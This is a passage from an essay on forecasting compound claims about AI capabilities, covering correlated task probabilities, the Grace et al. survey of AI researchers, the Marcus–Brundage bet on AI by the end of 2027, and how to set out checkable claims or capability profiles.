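The opposite error is to multiply the tasks' separate probabilities as if they were independent. A forecaster has to estimate each task's chance assuming the earlier ones have succeeded. In the example with fast and slow progress, the first task has an 80% chance. Once it has succeeded, fast progress looks more likely, so the second task's chance rises to 88%. After nine successes, the tenth has a 95% chance. Multiplying these rising chances gives 45%, while multiplying ten chances of 80% gives only 11%.

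A forecaster can also make a claim look unlikely by splitting it into more steps. Writing a bestseller becomes five steps if the forecaster lists plot, characters, dialogue, prose and revision separately. If each step has an 80% chance of success, multiplying them gives only 33%. But a system that can handle the first four at the level a bestseller needs can very probably revise a draft as well.

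Success at different AI tasks seems to have shared causes, since models that score well on one test usually score well on others. Forecasters' errors also tend to go in the same direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that both AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) had expected it to be slower. If forecasters have underestimated a common cause, many of their separate estimates will be too low, and the estimate for the joint claim will be even further off.

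### The survey of AI researchers

The wording of a joint claim can move its forecast date by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey received 1,714 usable answers about when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 answers were about when machines could do the same for every occupation.

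Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The average curve reached a 50% probability in 2047 for the claim covering every task, but not until 2116 for the claim covering every occupation.

That 69-year gap is hard to justify, because occupations consist of tasks, and a machine that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. The order of the questions may have contributed. Before respondents gave a date for all occupations, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last that machines could take over. They had just pictured the hardest part of the joint claim, while respondents asked about "every task" may have pictured typical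 tasks. If so, those who gave the later date had thought harder about what "every" requires. Some of the gap could also exist because only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, describes the estimate for occupations as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain a later date, but it conflicts with the question's instruction to "Think feasibility, not adoption". The report's conclusion that differing definitions cause only some of the disagreement about AGI is better supported. People with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

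Even the form of the answer affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until an event had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years. For machines that beat people at every task, the 50% date was 17 years away with the first form and 34 years away with the second.

### The survey's forecasts for a bestseller

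The researchers also gave dates for 39 narrower tasks, with about 250 estimates for each, including writing a novel or short story good enough to make the *New York Times* bestseller list. In the 2016 survey, the date by which AI had a 50% chance of doing this was 2049. By 2023 it was about 2030, according to AI Impacts, which runs the survey, and the expected wait had more than halved since 2022.

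These dates are estimates of when each task will become feasible. Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system to do it in under a year, even if it chose not to. A forecast of 2030 could therefore be correct even if no AI novel ever reaches the list. The forecast is also difficult to score, because if no laboratory tries, someone has to judge whether one could have succeeded.

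The respondents expected AI to write a bestseller 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. By November 2026, AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, while no acknowledged AI novel had made the *New York Times* list. AI may already be able to write a bestseller if a person plans and edits it, so the predicted order could still be right. But the forecast for mathematics was more than 20 years too late. Anyone who used the survey in 2023 to identify which part of the full-range standard AI would meet last would have worried much more about theorems than novels.

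A newer wave of the survey may be available. Katja Grace wrote in July 2025 that the 2024 results "should be out soon", in a reply to AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* Other groups have asked similar questions since then.

| Who answered | What AI has to do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Beat people at every task, at lower cost | 2047 |
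| AI researchers, 2023 | Beat people in every occupation, at lower cost | 2116 |
| Participants in an AI forecasting survey for 2025 | Beat people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Panel of AI experts, spring 2026 | Beat a top-tenth professional at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The 2030 date comes from the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which described its forecasters' expectations as fairly aggressive. The 2050 date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

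The panel's definition is a good model for a checkable claim because it specifies a human reference point, a range of tasks, a cost limit and a judge. Under this definition, AGI has arrived when more than half of the panel's members agree that it has. But the definition falls far short of the full-range standard. Only about one fund in 20 beats its index over 20 years, so an AI that matched a 90th-percentile fund manager would probably still trail the index.

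The experts gave a later date than the researchers had given in 2023, which is strange because the experts' target is easier. It leaves out physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and permits a higher cost. The median expert also gave a 20% chance that AGI by this definition would not arrive before 2100, which pushes the unconditional 50% date beyond 2050. The two surveys asked different people, and forecasting a panel's vote adds uncertainty because the members might disagree about whether a system meets the definition. A precise definition still makes forecasts easier to compare.

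### The Marcus and Brundage bet

The best-known bet on a joint claim about AI dates from 30 December 2024. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten tasks and agreed that Brundage would win if AI could do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Both consider eight successes strong evidence that the "general" in AGI has been achieved. The tasks fall into three levels, in list order.

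| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and its plot twists; answer questions about a new novel; write obituaries without invented facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Human experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

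Some of the tasks are harder than their level implies. The obituaries have to match those in *The New York Times* in length and quality, which few ordinary adults could manage.

Brundage needs AI to pass at least eight of the ten tasks. Only six are easier tasks, so even if AI passes all of those, it must also pass at least two of the four harder ones. If it fails one easier task, it needs three of the harder four, and if it fails two, it needs all four. If it fails three, Brundage loses the bet even if it passes every harder task.

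If Brundage loses the bet, he will give $20,000 to a charity of Gary Marcus's choice, and if Marcus loses, he will give $2,000 to one of Brundage's choice. At those stakes, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even (20/22), while Marcus needs only 9%. The odds therefore show that Brundage is very confident but reveal very little about what Marcus believes, as they warn in their post. Each man will donate his stake whoever wins, so the result only decides who picks the charities. In Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning, far below the 91% he needs.

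The rules concern feasibility, as in the survey, so the judges can count a task that nobody has attempted if a system could do it at a modest cost. The post suggests $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Ten completely separate systems would not count. Developers may adapt a system to a task, just as a screenwriter watches films first, but may not build one solely for that task. Both men must agree on the judges, who may take months, consult anyone and decide how general the winning systems are.

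The list includes none of the three popular feats. It has no investing task, and its video game task is to play new games rather than design hits. The books have to be of prize-winning quality but don't have to sell. This removes most of the luck of the market, but it makes the result depend on the judges' taste.

### How one ruling could decide the bet

The bet runs until the end of 2027, and the judges may have to interpret the strong results of 2026. Of the top four tasks, converting proofs into a form computers can check is the most likely to be achieved, since AI has already produced millions of lines of such mathematics. Marcus and Brundage later narrowed this task to 20 papers from different areas that rely on mathematics already in formal libraries, or reachable with a little extra reading. But the system has to succeed on all 20, so this task is itself a joint claim. If the system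 had a 95% chance of success on each paper, and the results were independent, it would pass only 36% of the time.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis might count as the Nobel-calibre discovery. But there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and Levent Alpöge steered the search, while the task allows only "little or no human involvement". It is also unclear whether a proof that people can't yet read shifts a paradigm. The judges could reasonably decide either way, or look instead at problems that AI solved from a single prompt.

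Suppose, generously to Brundage, that each of the six easier tasks and the conversion of proofs has a 95% chance of success, while the books and the screenplays have a 20% chance each. If all the tasks are independent and the judges accept a mathematical result as the discovery, Brundage has about a 79% chance of winning. If they reject it and nothing else qualifies, his chance is about 26%. The AI systems would be the same in both cases, so this one ruling could affect the result more than a year of technical progress.

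AI could also fail some of the easier tasks. The game task covers "almost any" new video game, but in mid-2026 AI agents still struggled to playtest real-time games. For the programming task, agents are good at writing long programs but worse at finding bugs that nobody has pointed out.

In the comments on Marcus and Brundage's post, one reader complained that the bet ignores repeatability, so a single lucky legal brief might count. The word "reliably" appears in only two of the ten tasks, those about novels and code, so the objection is fair unless the judges require repeated success on the others. Another reader pointed out that 10,000 lines of code can be easy or very hard to write, depending on the program and the language. Several said that prize-winning books and discoveries are a strange test of general intelligence because they are beyond nearly all humans. *A Definition of AGI*,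 which Marcus later co-wrote, sets a much lower bar.

Giving the judges broad discretion is a sensible answer to some of these complaints. A commenter, evidently one of the two men, suggests that an AI should pass if it explains why a film's ending is ambiguous. But discretion makes the bet harder to forecast, because a forecaster has to predict the judges' decisions as well as the technology.

### Partial success

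A forecast that combines several conditions can be mostly right and still fail. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, lists 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses among the 69 forecasts it has made since 2018. It grades a forecast "partial" when the direction was right but a specific condition was not met. Its success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if each partial success earns half a point. The scoring rule matters much more for the ten forecasts it made in 2025, where two hits and five partial successes give a rate of either 20% or 45%.

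One of the five was a forecast about opposition to data centres in the United States. That opposition became a campaign issue, according to State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*, but the forecast also required it to affect the results of the 2026 elections. Half credit shows that the forecast was partly right, but a grade for each condition would show which part. State of AI Report's list of open forecasts includes a vaguer one that reads only "AGI 2027," which nobody can grade without first choosing a definition of AGI.

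AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* scores each part of a long scenario of AI's future separately. It found, for example, that growth in computing power was mostly on pace, while AI's contribution to software research was behind. A single verdict on the whole scenario would have been "wrong", because no long story comes true in every detail, and readers would not have learned which trends to trust.

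Grading each task separately can still mislead if the outcomes share a cause. In the earlier example, the forecaster was right to give each task an 80% chance. But if progress were slow, AI would succeed at only three or four of the ten. The average squared gap between forecasts and results would then be about 0.43, worse than the 0.25 someone would get by giving every task a 50% chance. Ten forecasts about AI in the same year are therefore much weaker evidence of a forecaster's skill than ten forecasts about unrelated events.

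### A checkable version of the claim

The claim "AI can match the full range of top human achievements" leaves nine terms unspecified. The table shows how Marcus and Brundage handled each term and how a stricter claim could specify it.

| Term | Marcus and Brundage | A stricter claim |
|---|---|---|
| System | Not ten completely separate systems | One company's current general model, with one scaffold for every field |
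| Task list | Ten tasks, none of them physical | Novels, games, investing, mathematics, physics, biology, screenwriting, composing, architecture and history |
| Human reference point | From ordinary adults to the most proficient | The best living people in each field |
| Human involvement | "Little or no" for three tasks | One page of instructions per attempt, plus the editing and publicity a human would get |
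| Attempts | No limit | A fixed number per field, all registered in advance |
| Cost | About $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks per task | The same, plus normal publishing or trading costs |
| Date | End of 2027 | 1 January 2028 to 31 December 2035 |
| Judge | A panel with broad discretion | A panel that publishes a test for each field before the start |
| Pass mark | Eight of ten | Eight of ten, with every result published |

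In full, the stricter claim is that between 2028 and 2035, one company's general model will pass tests set at the level of the best living people in at least eight of those ten fields, within the limits in the table. People can dispute the numbers and fields, but they should do so before the results arrive.

The panel would need a concrete test for each field. For the three popular feats, the tests might be as follows.

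| Field | Test | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Novels | Two national bestsellers under new pen names, and readers in blind comparisons like them at least as much as new novels by leading authors | 60 novels |
| Games | One game that sells five million copies within a year | 20 games |
| Investing | A higher return than an S&P 500 fund over all eight years, after costs and for the same risk, by a margin that luck is unlikely to explain | One declared account |

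The pass mark has to suit the number of attempts. Suppose again that 0.5% of a mediocre system's novels become bestsellers and 5% of a talented system's do. If the pass mark is at least two bestsellers in 60 independent attempts, the mediocre system has about a 4% chance of passing and the talented one has about an 81% chance. With only 20 attempts, the talented system's chance falls to 26%. In investing, a *t*-statistic of 2 over eight years requires an information ratio of about 0.7, so a good investor with a ratio of 0.5 would probably fail.

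The best reason not to require ten passes out of ten is that a capable system could fail by bad luck. Suppose a system equals the best people in every field and has an 81% chance of passing each test. If the results are independent, it would pass all ten only 12% of the time, but at least eight 71% of the time. Requiring a pass on every test is therefore a poor standard when the tests are noisy, even if "all" reasonably describes the ability.

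The eight-of-ten rule also has a drawback, because a system could pass while failing in novels, games or investing, or even in two of these, though they are the feats people most often name. Of the 45 ways to fail exactly two fields, 24 include at least one of these three. Someone who cares about them should make a separate claim that requires all three.

This version also leaves out some of what people mean by the full range, including sport, surgery and other physical skills, which Hassabis would require. Its ten fields are only a sample of human achievement, and developers who know the list can prepare for it. The panel could reduce that problem by drawing the fields at random from a long catalogue after the system is ready. But no sample can establish that AI matches people at everything. Even a perfect score on ten random fields would show, with 95% confidence, only that the system could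 pass in at least about three quarters of the catalogue.

The joint claim also reduces eight years of results to a yes or a no. A system that passed seven tests would get the same verdict as one that passed none, and nobody could settle a close case before the investment record ended in 2035.

### The claim as a profile

A profile reports each feat separately and doesn't combine them. Using results from earlier sections, one for December 2026 might begin like this.

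| Feat | Best documented result | System | Human involvement | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | An ebook with substantial AI text that sold 80,431 copies in a year | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Game | *Slotbound*, over 200,000 copies in six days | AI coding tools and generative AI | One developer directed the work for months | The developer's first release |
| Investing | No record long enough to count | – | – | – |
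| Mathematics | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Claude | A mathematician steered the search | Unknown |

The gaps show researchers what to record next time. The table also clearly shows that these results don't come from one known system. Anyone can update a single row without waiting for the others, so a slow field such as investing doesn't hold up the rest.

But a profile can't settle a bet, because each side can point to the rows it likes. Someone who wants to say that AI has matched human achievement can quietly leave out the weak rows. A profile also needs the same definitions as the joint claim, since "best documented result" means little without the number of attempts and the amount of human help.

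A profile of forecasts also doesn't show how the tasks are related. If ten tasks each have an 80% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed could be anywhere from zero to 80%. Forecasters should therefore give a probability for each task, a separate one for the joint claim, and their reasons for expecting the tasks to succeed or fail together.
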